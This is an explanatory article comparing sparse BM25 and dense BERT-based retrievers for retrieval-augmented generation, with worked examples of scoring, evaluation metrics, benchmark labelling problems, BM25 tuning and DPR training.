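# Sparse and Dense Retrievers in Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Accuracy, Causes and Attack Surface

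## What a retriever does and how its accuracy is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives a language model the most promising text to answer a question from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method became popular because a model's own knowledge stops when its training ends and doesn't include a client's files. The retriever is the component that searches. It ranks the collection's passages for a query and returns the top k, where k is usually between five and a hundred. The reader is the model that writes or extracts the answer from those passages.

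Retrievers fall into two main families. Sparse retrievers score the words that a query and a passage share, and the standard formula is BM25. Dense retrievers compare short lists of numbers that a trained neural network computes from each text. The best-known early example is the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which Facebook AI built in 2020 on BERT, a language model from Google. The choice of family determines which passages the reader receives, so it affects how often the answer is right and what an attacker can achieve by planting documents in the collection.

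### One question through the system

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document in its collection into passages, because a whole article is long and covers too many subjects for one score to describe. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), the paper that introduced DPR, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 separate blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Fixed blocks are quick to make but can split an idea between two passages. Some newer systems let a model choose the boundaries, which requires an extra pass over the collection.

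The system then builds an index, a data structure that makes the passages quick to search. When the question arrives, the retriever ranks the passages, and by default the system pastes the top k into the reader's prompt with the question. A larger k makes the answer more likely to be included, but Tang and colleagues warn that models use evidence less well as the prompt grows. In newer "agentic" systems, the language model chooses when to search and how to word the query, sometimes searching several times for one question, but each search still needs a retriever.

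### Sparse and dense vectors

Suppose the whole collection is four short passages. Ignoring function words and treating "cats" and "cat" as the same term leaves a vocabulary of twelve terms: battery, car, cat, day, feline, fifteen, four, last, lifespan, live, sleep, year. A sparse vector has one entry for each term, in that order, so "Cats live about fifteen years" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The question becomes a vector with ones at "cat" and "live" and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product) counts the shared terms. BM25 also uses a dot product but replaces the ones with weights for rarity, frequency and passage length.

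A dense vector is shorter than a sparse one, and almost all of its entries are non-zero. DPR's vectors have 768 numbers, none of which represents a particular word. In the table, each passage has a vector of three invented numbers, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0).

| Passage | Terms shared with the question | Sparse score | Dense vector | Dense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cats live about fifteen years. | cat, live | 2 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.94 |
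| 2. A feline's lifespan is fifteen years. | none | 0 | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.92 |
| 3. Cats sleep all day. | cat | 1 | (0.9, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.60 |
| 4. A car battery lasts four years. | none | 0 | (−0.1, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.34 |

With k = 2, the sparse retriever returns passages 1 and 3, and the dense retriever returns passages 1 and 2. This example was chosen to favour the dense retriever. A question about a part number or an unusual surname could just as easily favour the sparse one.

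The two kinds of vector need different indexes. A sparse score is a sum over terms, and a term missing from the query or the passage adds nothing to it. An inverted index therefore stores, for every term, a list of the passages that contain it. Here "cat" leads to passages 1 and 3, and "live" leads to passage 1. The search reads those two lists, adds up the weights for each passage and skips passages 2 and 4. A six-word query reads only six lists, even in a collection of millions of passages.

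Dense vectors do not allow this shortcut, because every passage has some score against every query. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, state formally that the dense score does not break down into separate contributions from terms. The simplest method is to compare the query with every stored vector. Large systems mostly use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a promising part of the collection and sometimes misses a close vector. One common design links each vector to a set of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query.

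Dense indexes take longer to build. For their 21 million passages, Karpukhin and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to build an inverted index. Computing the embeddings (the learned vectors) took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the nearest-neighbour index took another 8.5 hours. Query speed depends on the set-up. Their dense index, held in memory, handled 995 questions a second, while BM25, read from a file, handled 23.7 a second per processor thread. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on one million documents, with DPR comparing the query with every vector. BM25 was faster on an ordinary processor, taking 20 milliseconds to DPR's 230, but a graphics processor cut DPR's time to 19. The BM25 index took up 0.4 gigabytes and the dense index 3, which is about the size of 768 four-byte numbers per document.

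### Why rerankers see only a shortlist

DPR embeds the question and the passage separately, so the system can compute passage vectors before it receives a question. However, the network never processes the two texts together. A reranker takes the question and one passage as a single input, so each word of the question can affect how the network interprets each word of the passage. This allows a finer judgement of relevance, but the system can't compute the score in advance because it depends on both texts.

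Rerankers are too slow to run on a whole collection. When Thakur and colleagues reranked the top 100 BM25 results, each query took 450 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 6.1 seconds without one. Even at the faster rate, scoring all one million documents would take more than an hour per question. Systems therefore use a faster retriever to pick a shortlist, which the reranker then reorders. The reranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever left out, so the retriever limits how accurate the later steps can be.

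### Scoring a ranking

Top-k accuracy is the measure closest to what a reader needs. It is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. A program can compute it simply by searching the retrieved text for the answer string. This slightly overstates accuracy, because a passage can contain an answer string such as "fifteen" without being relevant to the question.

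The other common measures rely on relevance labels, which are human judgements that a passage is relevant to a query. Suppose a query has two relevant passages in the collection, and a retriever places them at ranks 2 and 5.

Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k. Here recall@3 is 0.5 and recall@10 is 1. Order within the top k doesn't affect recall@k, so recall@10 would still be 1 if the two relevant passages ranked 9th and 10th.

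Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first relevant passage. A query scores 1 if that passage is at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2, 1/3 at rank 3, and so on. MRR is the average of these scores over all queries. In MRR@10, a query scores 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The example scores 0.5 because its first relevant passage is at rank 2, and the passage at rank 5 doesn't affect the score.

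The full name of nDCG@10 is normalized discounted cumulative gain at ten. It counts every relevant passage in the top ten but gives less credit further down:

DCG@10 = sum over ranks i = 1 to 10 of (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

Here relᵢ is the label of the passage at rank i. With yes-or-no labels, the numerator is 1 for a relevant passage and 0 for any other. Graded labels can give a highly relevant passage a larger numerator. In the example, the relevant passages at ranks 2 and 5 contribute 1/log₂3 = 0.631 and 1/log₂6 = 0.387, for a DCG of 1.018. The best possible ranking would put them at ranks 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. Dividing the actual DCG by the ideal one gives an nDCG@10 of 0.624.

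Researchers average these scores over all queries in a test set and often call a difference of 0.01 a "point". Averages from different test sets are not comparable. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, call such comparisons "entirely meaningless" because the documents and the difficulty of the queries differ.

### The main benchmarks

Three collections supply much of the evidence on sparse and dense retrieval. For the first, *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues took real Google queries and had annotators mark the answer on one Wikipedia page per question. Retrieval researchers withhold that page and make the system search across Wikipedia. DPR's version has 21 million passages to search and BEIR's has 2.68 million, so a score on one is a poor predictor of a score on the other.

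The MS MARCO dataset (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) contains about a million questions from Bing's search logs and 8.8 million passages from web pages. Its passage-ranking task has over 500,000 training queries, which is why neural retrievers are usually trained on it. BEIR combines 18 existing datasets covering nine tasks, including fact checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions. Their collections range from 3,600 to 15 million documents.

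A test is in-domain when its data resemble the retriever's training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. For a retriever trained only on MS MARCO, the held-out MS MARCO queries are an in-domain test, and most of BEIR is out-of-domain. The same dataset can be in-domain for one retriever and out-of-domain for another. Natural Questions, which is part of BEIR, is out-of-domain for that retriever but in-domain for DPR, which was trained on it. BM25 is not trained on labelled queries, though users sometimes use them to tune two of its settings.

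### When relevant passages have no label

Annotators cannot check millions of passages against every query, so they label only a small part of each collection, and standard scoring programs treat every unlabelled passage as irrelevant. Suppose the passage at rank 1 in the worked example also answered the question, but no annotator had seen it. Labelling it relevant would make the DCG 2.018 and the ideal DCG 2.131, raising nDCG@10 from the recorded 0.624 to 0.947.

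MS MARCO is especially prone to this problem. Bing supplied about ten passages per question, and editors marked those they used in writing an answer. Bajaj and colleagues themselves describe the labels as incomplete. Of the 6,980 development queries, 94% have one labelled passage. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to compare that passage with the top result of a system that used BM25 followed by two BERT rerankers. Where the two passages differed, the workers preferred the system's choice 58.6% of the time. The researchers estimated that the workers erred roughly a third of the time, but the result still makes it hard to treat the labelled passage as the best one.

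Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, but the order of systems usually changes little when the assessor changes. Lin and colleagues cite about 60% as a typical overlap between two assessors' judgements, yet the rank correlation between the resulting orders tends to be above 0.9 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order). *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection* (2021) reports that extra positive labels raise scores but leave the order of systems fairly stable. The order was less stable when Arabzadeh and colleagues replaced the labels for 500 queries with the passages that crowd workers preferred. The correlation across 16 systems was 0.65, and the order changed most near the top. Large gaps on MS MARCO are therefore probably reliable, but gaps of a point or two between strong systems are not.

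Missing labels bias a comparison of sparse and dense retrievers if they lower one side's scores more than the other's. Many test collections use pooling, in which assessors judge only the top results from a group of systems. If those systems mostly match words, a passage that answers the query in different words may never reach an assessor. Thakur and colleagues tested this on TREC-COVID, a BEIR dataset of coronavirus research. Assessors had not seen 6.4% of BM25's top-ten results, compared with 14.4% for the dense retriever ANCE and 31.8% for another, TAS-B. They then judged 980 of the missing query-document pairs without knowing which system had found them. BM25's nDCG@10 rose from 0.656 to 0.668, while ANCE's rose from 0.654 to 0.735, putting it clearly ahead. TAS-B also improved but, at 0.555, remained well behind BM25, so missing labels explained only part of its deficit.

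The distortion also grows as retrievers improve. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) used a language model to judge whether the five documents retrieved for each of 858 dialogue turns contained the answer. With their weakest retriever, BM25 on the latest turn alone, about 614 of the five-document sets had no labelled document, but 28% of those sets contained the answer. With their strongest, a sparse-dense hybrid, only about 158 sets had no labelled document, but 72% of those contained the answer. In one case, the question was why glucose meters ignore other sugars. The retriever found a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with glucose, but the benchmark counted it as wrong.

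A lenient judge could produce such figures, so Kochergin and Konovalov also gave the document sets from three retrievers to a small reader model. They looked at questions where the documents supposedly lacked the answer but the judge had marked them as sufficient. The reader correctly answered 62–67% of these questions with the documents and 1% without any.

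## The case for lexical scoring: how BM25 works

BM25, short for "Best Matching 25", gives a passage points for each query word it contains. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the same mentions add less in a long passage than in a short one. The formula dates from 1994, when Stephen Robertson and colleagues used it in their Okapi search system. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes BM25 as a compromise between two earlier formulas, BM11 and BM15. Most practitioners now use the version in Lucene, the open-source search library inside Elasticsearch.

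### The formula

The score of a passage is a sum over the terms of the query:

score = sum over query terms of IDF × (k₁ + 1) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

Here tf (term frequency) is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length in words and Lavg is the average length in the collection. The user chooses k₁ and b. IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the term is. In Lucene's version,

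IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the term.

Suppose a collection of repair manuals has 10,000 passages, and an engineer searches for "E4127 pump". The error code occurs in 2 passages and "pump" in 200. The IDF is ln(1 + 9,998.5 / 2.5) = 8.29 for the code and ln(1 + 9,800.5 / 200.5) = 3.91 for "pump".

The rest of the formula adjusts these weights for term frequency and passage length. In a passage of average length, L / Lavg is 1, so b has no effect. With k₁ = 0.9, the formula then multiplies each IDF by 1.9 × tf / (tf + 0.9). This multiplier is 1 for one mention, 1.31 for two and 1.65 for six. It levels off below 1.9 however often the word appears, an effect called saturation.

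| Passage of average length | Points for "E4127" | Points for "pump" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Each term once | 8.29 | 3.91 | 12.20 |
| B. "pump" six times, no code | 0 | 6.46 | 6.46 |
| C. The code once, no "pump" | 8.29 | 0 | 8.29 |

At this setting, "pump" can add no more than 3.91 × 1.9 = 7.43 points to the score of a passage of average length. Passage B would still score below passage C even if it repeated the word a hundred times. A higher k₁ delays saturation. With k₁ = 2, six mentions of "pump" add 8.80 points and B overtakes C. With k₁ = 0, the score depends only on whether a word appears, regardless of how often.

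The setting b controls how much length matters. The next table gives the score of passage A, with each term once, at different lengths.

| Length of passage A | b = 0 | b = 0.4 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 12.20 | 13.48 | 15.99 |
| Average | 12.20 | 12.20 | 12.20 |
| Twice the average | 12.20 | 10.26 | 8.28 |
| Ten times the average | 12.20 | 4.51 | 2.32 |

With b = 0.4, a version of A ten times the average length scores 4.51, so it ranks below passage B, which never mentions the code. This length penalty matters little when all passages are about the same length, but it can matter a great deal when a system indexes whole documents.

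Some versions of BM25, including Lucene's since version 8, leave out the factor (k₁ + 1). Passages A and B then score 6.42 and 3.40. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking because the factor is the same for every term.

### Where the formula comes from

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive BM25 from the principle that a search system should rank documents by their probability of being relevant. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same order as ranking by the probability of seeing a document's words if it is relevant, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is not.

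Two assumptions simplify the ratio. The first is that words occur independently of each other, both among relevant passages and among irrelevant ones. The second is that words outside the query carry no information about relevance. The ratio then becomes a product with one factor per query term, and its logarithm is a sum, so BM25 can score each term separately and add the results. The independence assumption is false, since words like "pump" and "valve" tend to appear together. Robertson and Zaragoza concede this but point out that naive Bayes classifiers make the same assumption and still work well.

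To get the rarity weight, suppose that only a term's presence counts. Let p be the probability that a relevant passage contains the term and s the probability that an irrelevant one does. The term's weight is then

log [p × (1 − s) / (s × (1 − p))]

Without relevance judgments, p is unknown, so the derivation sets it to 0.5 and it cancels out. Almost every passage is irrelevant to any one query, so s is roughly n / N. This leaves log [(N − n) / n], and adding 0.5 to both counts prevents infinite values. The result is negative for terms that occur in more than half of the passages. Lucene prevents this by adding 1 inside the logarithm (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020, *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*).

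Saturation comes from a model in which a passage either is or isn't about the concept a term names, and the term occurs more often, on average, in passages that are. Each mention of "pump" is further evidence that the passage is about pumps. Once that is nearly certain, another mention adds almost nothing, so the weight approaches a ceiling. The exact formula for this curve depends on three quantities that are hard to estimate, so Robertson and his colleagues replaced it with tf / (tf + k), which has about the right shape.

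The length adjustment is also a compromise. The system should divide a document's word counts by its length if the document is long because its author is wordy, but not if it is long because it covers more material. Real collections contain both kinds of long document, so b lets the user choose a point between full adjustment (b = 1) and none (b = 0).

The theory does not determine k₁ or b. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances, though the best values depend on the documents and queries. Pyserini, a toolkit many retrieval researchers use, defaults to k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, both below these ranges.

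### The operational argument

The case for BM25 is largely practical. First, it needs no training. In *BM25S*, Lù (2024) gives this as one reason lexical methods remain widely used, along with their speed and ease of use across many languages. A hospital or law firm can index its files without first collecting thousands of example questions, and it has no trained model that could go out of date.

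New documents are also easy to add. The system splits a new passage into terms and adds the passage to each term's list. A new error code has a high weight as soon as the manual containing it is indexed, because the code is rare. A dense retriever can also add documents without retraining, but it has to run each one through a neural network that may not have been trained on text containing the code.

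Unlike a dense score, a BM25 score can be traced to particular words. In the example, 8.29 of passage A's 12.20 points come from the code and 3.91 from "pump". If a bad passage ranks first, an engineer can see which word put it there and correct the tokeniser, the settings or the document.

Lexical search also takes little computation, although speed comparisons often confuse the effect of the method with that of the software. Lin (2024), in *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, reduced this problem by running both kinds of search in Lucene on the same desktop computer, without a graphics processor. The dense retriever was BGE, a newer model than DPR. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with 5.4 million documents, BM25 answered 470 queries a second. BGE answered 47 with an approximate index and 7.2 when it compared the query with every vector. Computing the query's vector explains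 only part of the gap, because even with those vectors prepared in advance, BGE answered only 63 queries a second with the approximate index. Building that index took 35 minutes, not counting the time to embed the documents.

BM25's speed advantage depends on the size of the collection. On 5,183 scientific abstracts, Lin measured 280 queries a second for BM25 and about 190 for BGE, a difference that few users would notice. BM25 can also be less accurate. On FEVER, its nDCG@10 was 0.651, against 0.863 for BGE. On BioASQ, a biomedical collection of 15 million documents, BM25 was both faster and more accurate, with an nDCG@10 of 0.522 against 0.415.

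A slow implementation can erase BM25's speed advantage. On Natural Questions, Lù found that Rank-BM25, a popular Python package, handled one query every ten seconds, while BM25S handled about 42 a second. BM25S calculates the score of every term in every passage when it builds the index, so answering a query only requires looking up scores and adding them. But each new passage slightly changes the term counts and the average length, so the stored scores gradually become out of date.

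Tang and colleagues consider sparse retrieval often the safer choice for identifiers, proper names and code snippets. BM25 matches the code "E4127" only to itself and gives it most of the weight because it is rare. *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (2026) reports that changing the IDF formula to separate very rare terms more strongly improved searches of Go code, mainly through terms that occur in only one or two documents. The change made no difference for Python, where the queries had no rare identifiers.

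Exact matching has a new use now that language models write many search queries. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents on 830 difficult research questions with five retrievers. The agents seldom searched in full sentences, instead writing strings of keywords, numbers and quoted phrases, such as "90+7" (a minute of stoppage time in a football match) with an attendance figure. When the retrievers returned passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 57.2% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 41.7% with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a dense retriever with eight billion parameters. The other agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, also did better with BM25 (44.5%) than with the dense retriever (35.7%), but it did best with SPLADE-v3 (46.6%), a sparse retriever whose term weights come from a neural network.

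### How the settings change the baseline

Researchers usually judge a new retriever by its margin over BM25, so a badly configured BM25 makes the new retriever look better than it is. The original DPR paper, for example, reported BM25 figures that were too low. Low figures rarely come from the version of the formula used. Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight versions on three newspaper collections and found no significant differences. They note that more mundane choices, such as which common words to ignore, often have larger effects.

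BM25's results depend partly on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into terms. If a manual prints "E-4127" and the tokeniser splits it at the hyphen, a search for "E4127" will not match it. *AgentIR* (2026) reports that its BM25 scored about a point below Lucene's on a set of financial questions, and traces the gap to stock tickers, possessives and compounds such as "401(k)".

BERT's tokeniser breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, which suits a neural network but can harm lexical search. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) reports that using this tokeniser with BM25 lowered average nDCG@10 across the 18 BEIR datasets from 0.424 to 0.404. The fragments of a long technical word often have several meanings, so they match irrelevant documents. BioASQ, which has a biomedical vocabulary, had the largest drop, from 0.523 to 0.419.

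A poor word-level tokeniser can reduce BM25's accuracy even more. *MultiReQA* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested BM25 on finding the sentence that answers a question from Natural Questions. With a tokeniser that did not normalise the text (for instance, by removing differences in capitalisation), BM25 ranked a correct sentence first for 10.1% of questions. With BERT's tokeniser and normalisation, the figure was 25.3%. A fine-tuned BERT retriever scored 36.2%, which was about 26 points higher than BM25 with the first tokeniser and 11 points higher than BM25 with the second.

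Stemming reduces related forms such as "pumps" and "pumping" to one term. In Lù's tests on BEIR, stemming raised average nDCG@10 from 0.384 to 0.397, while removing common words made almost no difference. The effect of stemming varied by dataset. It raised the score on Quora's duplicate questions from 0.748 to 0.804 but lowered the score on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, from 0.358 to 0.331.

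The best k₁ and b also vary between datasets. Changing them from 1.5 and 0.75 to 0.9 and 0.4 raised Lù's average by only 0.014. On FEVER, however, nDCG@10 rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and on ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments, it fell from 0.493 to 0.408. Indexing the title separately from the body can matter as much. Together, these choices produce very different BM25 baselines on the same dataset:

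| BM25 set-up on FEVER | nDCG@10 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ = 1.5, b = 0.75 | 0.481 | Lù |
| k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 0.638 | Lù |
| Title and body indexed together | 0.651 | *Resources for Brewing BEIR* |
| Title and body indexed separately | 0.753 | *Resources for Brewing BEIR* |

The dense retriever TAS-B scores 0.700 on FEVER, higher than three of these baselines but lower than the fourth. Separate titles do not always help, and on BioASQ they lowered BM25's score from 0.523 to 0.465.

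When queries are long, a BM25 implementation must also choose how to weight words that the query repeats. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues could not at first reproduce the published BM25 results on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries are often several sentences long. They found that the original software had applied BM25's weighting to the query as well as to the documents, a detail that the benchmark's documentation barely covered. Weighting the query raised BM25's average nDCG@10 from 0.137 to 0.148, which moved it from about level with BGE (0.138) to slightly ahead. The best dense retriever trained for reasoning tasks still scored much higher, at 0.369. The researchers also tested five other groups of benchmarks and found that the benefit was largely confined to BRIGHT.

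BM25's settings can greatly affect its accuracy on long documents. Meng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b search whole web pages, which averaged about 7,800 tokens. With BM25 at Pyserini's defaults, the agent answered 25.9% of questions correctly, the lowest score among the five retrievers tested. With k₁ = 10 and b = 1, which penalise length far more heavily, it answered 50.6%, the highest score. They chose those values using the test questions, so the comparison favours BM25. But settings that had already worked for documents in MS MARCO (k₁ = 3.8, b = 0.87) gave 44.3%, still better than both single-vector dense retrievers. Splitting pages into passages removes most of the problem, because passages vary much less in length.

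Despite effects of this size, papers often omit these settings. *Toward Reproducible Baselines* (2016) calls the phrase "we used BM25" "woefully under-specified" and cites four systems that were all described as implementing BM25 but differed widely in accuracy. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a benchmark on Indian knowledge systems, follows better practice. It names the software, the indexed field, the stemmer, the treatment of common words and both parameters, and states that nobody tuned them on the test questions.

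### When no words match

BM25 gives a passage a score of zero if it shares no terms with the query, whatever the values of k₁ and b. This happens to "A feline's lifespan is fifteen years" in the earlier example about how long cats live. Stemming can match "lives" to "live" but not "feline" to "cat".

BM25 also ignores word order, so it gives "the pump damaged the valve" and "the valve damaged the pump" the same score. Robertson and Zaragoza regard this as a smaller problem than it seems. They suggest that people could usually judge a document's relevance even if its words were scrambled, and attempts to add word positions to the formula have brought only small gains.

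Robertson and Zaragoza's framework includes a partial remedy for missing words, called blind feedback. The system runs the search once, assumes that the top five or ten results are relevant, adds characteristic words from them to the query and searches again. In the cat example, the first search finds "Cats live about fifteen years", which contributes "fifteen" and "year". The second search can reach the passage about felines, but "year" also brings in the one about car batteries. They report that blind feedback can improve results on average but tends to fail on difficult queries, where the first results may be poor. If the first search finds nothing, the system has no words to add.

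## The case for learned embeddings: how a BERT retriever is trained

Dense retrieval doesn't depend on shared words as BM25 does. Developers train a neural network on questions paired with the passages that answer them, until it gives a question and its answer passage similar vectors even when the wording differs. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage that answers it describes an actor best known for portraying "the villain Sauron". BM25 can match "lord" and "rings", but many other passages contain those words, and "bad guy" matches nothing in this one. A network that represents "bad guy" and "villain" similarly can rank the passage highly, though the example is an illustration and not a test result.

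Supporters of dense retrieval also argue that it improves with data. BM25 has only two settings to adjust, whereas training on examples can change every weight in a neural network. A dense retriever can therefore adapt to a particular kind of question.

Dense vectors have been used for search since latent semantic analysis was introduced in 1990, but until 2020 they had usually been less accurate than sparse vectors when used on their own. Researchers generally believed that a good dense retriever needed a very large number of labelled pairs. In 2019, ORQA became the first such system to beat BM25 at answering questions from an open collection, but it relied on an extra, computationally intensive stage of training, in which the network had to find the block of text that a sentence came from. Karpukhin and colleagues set out to show that ordinary pairs of questions and passages were enough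 to train a good dense retriever.

### From text to vector

DPR has two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. Both start as the same BERT network, and training then changes each one separately. BERT splits a text into tokens and adds a special marker at the start. Each of its layers then updates every token's vector using information from all the others. DPR uses the marker's final vector, a list of 768 numbers, as the embedding of the whole text. BERT's original training consisted largely of guessing hidden words and did not make these vectors suitable for search.

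The similarity of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of their vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q is the question encoder and E_P the passage encoder. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, which worked about as well, and cosine similarity, which worked less well.

After training, the passage encoder embeds the 21 million Wikipedia passages, and FAISS, an open-source library for vector search, indexes the embeddings. When a question arrives, only the question encoder has to run.

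### The loss

Each training example has a question, one passage that answers it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). The loss is a number that is small when the positive scores well above the negatives:

loss = −ln [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + sum over negatives of e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

The fraction in brackets can be read as the probability that the model assigns to the correct passage. Suppose the correct passage has a similarity score of 82 and two wrong ones have scores of 80 and 77. The fraction depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 82 from each leaves it unchanged and keeps the numbers manageable.

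| Passage | Similarity | e^(similarity − 82) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| Wrong, close | 80 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| Wrong, further off | 77 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The loss is −ln 0.876, or about 0.13. If the closer wrong passage had scored 83 instead of 80, the probability of the correct passage would have been 0.27 and the loss about 1.3.

After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights of both encoders slightly to reduce the loss. This tends to raise the score of the correct passage and lower the others. The downward pressure on a wrong passage's score is proportional to its probability, so the passage scoring 80 gets 20 times as much as the one scoring 77. A wrong passage scoring 60 would have a probability below one in a billion, and the model would learn almost nothing from it. The choice of negatives therefore has a large effect on what the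 model learns.

### Choosing the negatives

Comparing each question with all 21 million passages during training would be impractical, because the encoder changes at every step and the vectors would need recomputing. DPR instead takes a batch of B questions with their B correct passages and uses each question's passage as a negative for all the others. One matrix multiplication gives all B × B similarities. The correct pairs lie on the diagonal, and each row supplies one training example. Here is an invented batch of three:

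| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Probability of correct passage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | **82** | 80 | 77 | 0.876 | 0.13 |
| Question 2 | 71 | **79** | 70 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| Question 3 | 68 | 74 | **75** | 0.731 | 0.31 |

The method, called in-batch negatives, saves much computation. With a batch of 128, the encoders process 256 texts and produce 16,384 scored pairs. Giving each question 127 negatives of its own would require encoding another 16,256 passages.

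Most in-batch negatives are about unrelated subjects, so they are easy to reject. The model can rule out a passage on tax law as an answer to the Sauron question just by recognising the topic. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added a hard negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. For the Sauron question, this might be a passage about the film's music. It shares the words "Lord of the Rings" with the question, so the model has to learn that matching those words is not enough. Each hard negative also serves as a negative for every other question in the batch.

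They compared these choices on the development questions of Natural Questions:

| Negatives for each question | Top-5 accuracy | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0% | 64.3% |
| 7 BM25 passages without the answer | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| 7 correct passages for other questions, from the whole training set | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 7 correct passages for other questions, from the same batch | 51.1% | 69.1% |
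| 31 from the same batch | 52.1% | 70.8% |
| 127 from the same batch | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| 31 from the same batch and 32 chosen by BM25 | 65.0% | 77.3% |
| 127 from the same batch and 128 chosen by BM25 | 65.8% | 78.0% |

BM25 passages help mainly because they are difficult negatives, since adding more easy ones helps much less. Going from 31 to 127 in-batch negatives raised top-20 accuracy by 2.2 points, while adding 32 BM25 passages to the original 31 raised it by 6.5. A second BM25 passage per question did not help further. When BM25 passages were the only negatives, they were no better than random ones at top-20, perhaps because a model trained only on near misses learns little about rejecting unrelated text.

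Some negatives are mislabelled because the procedure checks only that the answer string is missing. A passage that gives the answer in different words can become a negative, and training then teaches the model to rank it lower.

### How many labelled pairs it takes

The main test of the old belief that dense retrievers need a lot of training data was to train DPR on smaller samples of Natural Questions. With only 1,000 pairs, DPR had higher top-k accuracy than BM25 on the development questions. Its accuracy rose steadily as the training set grew to about 59,000 pairs.

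This result is impressive, but BERT had already learned a great deal about English from unlabelled text, so it needed the 1,000 pairs only to adapt to search, not to learn what words mean. The paper's BM25 figures were also too low, so the dense retriever might have needed more than 1,000 pairs to beat a stronger baseline.

When Karpukhin and colleagues pooled the training data from four datasets, accuracy rose most on the smallest, CuratedTREC, which had only 1,125 usable pairs of its own. Accuracy fell slightly on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

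BM25 also supplied some of the positives. Three of the five datasets had questions and answers but no labelled passages, so the researchers used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer and discarded the question if none of the top 100 did. This favours questions that BM25 can already handle over those where dense retrieval is supposed to help most. The loss of quality appears small, however. When the researchers replaced the labelled passages in Natural Questions with BM25's choices, top-20 accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.1%, although for this test they searched with the question and answer together, which makes a suitable passage easier to find.

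### What changed after DPR

Later dense retrievers kept DPR's basic design but changed how the network learns. DPR's hard negatives come from BM25 and stay the same throughout training, so the model eventually learns to reject them easily. ANCE (2020) instead searches the collection with the partly trained retriever and uses the irrelevant passages it ranks highly as new negatives. These stay difficult as the model improves, but finding them requires re-embedding the collection several times during training.

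Contriever (2021) reduced the need for labels by using two random excerpts from the same document as a matching pair and excerpts from other documents as negatives. Anyone with a large collection of text can produce millions of such pairs without labelling. Developers often fine-tune the model on labelled questions afterwards, because two excerpts from one document are not a question and its answer.

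Distillation replaces yes-or-no labels with the scores of a stronger model, the teacher, which is often a reranker. TAS-B (2021) trains the retriever, the student, to reproduce the teacher's margin between a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. If the teacher scores the two passages 9 and 4 and the student scores them 82 and 80, the margins are 5 and 2, and the loss is (5 − 2)² = 9. Distillation helps with mislabelled negatives, because a good teacher gives a high score to a passage that answers the question even if the dataset labels it irrelevant.

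Developers also use distillation to make large embedding models smaller. *Giga-Embeddings* (Minkin, 2026) describes training a 480-million-parameter model to match the pattern of similarities that a larger teacher produces. The method works even if the two models' vectors differ in length. The small model scored higher on a Russian benchmark (70.98) than the competing model FRIDA, despite having 42% fewer parameters.

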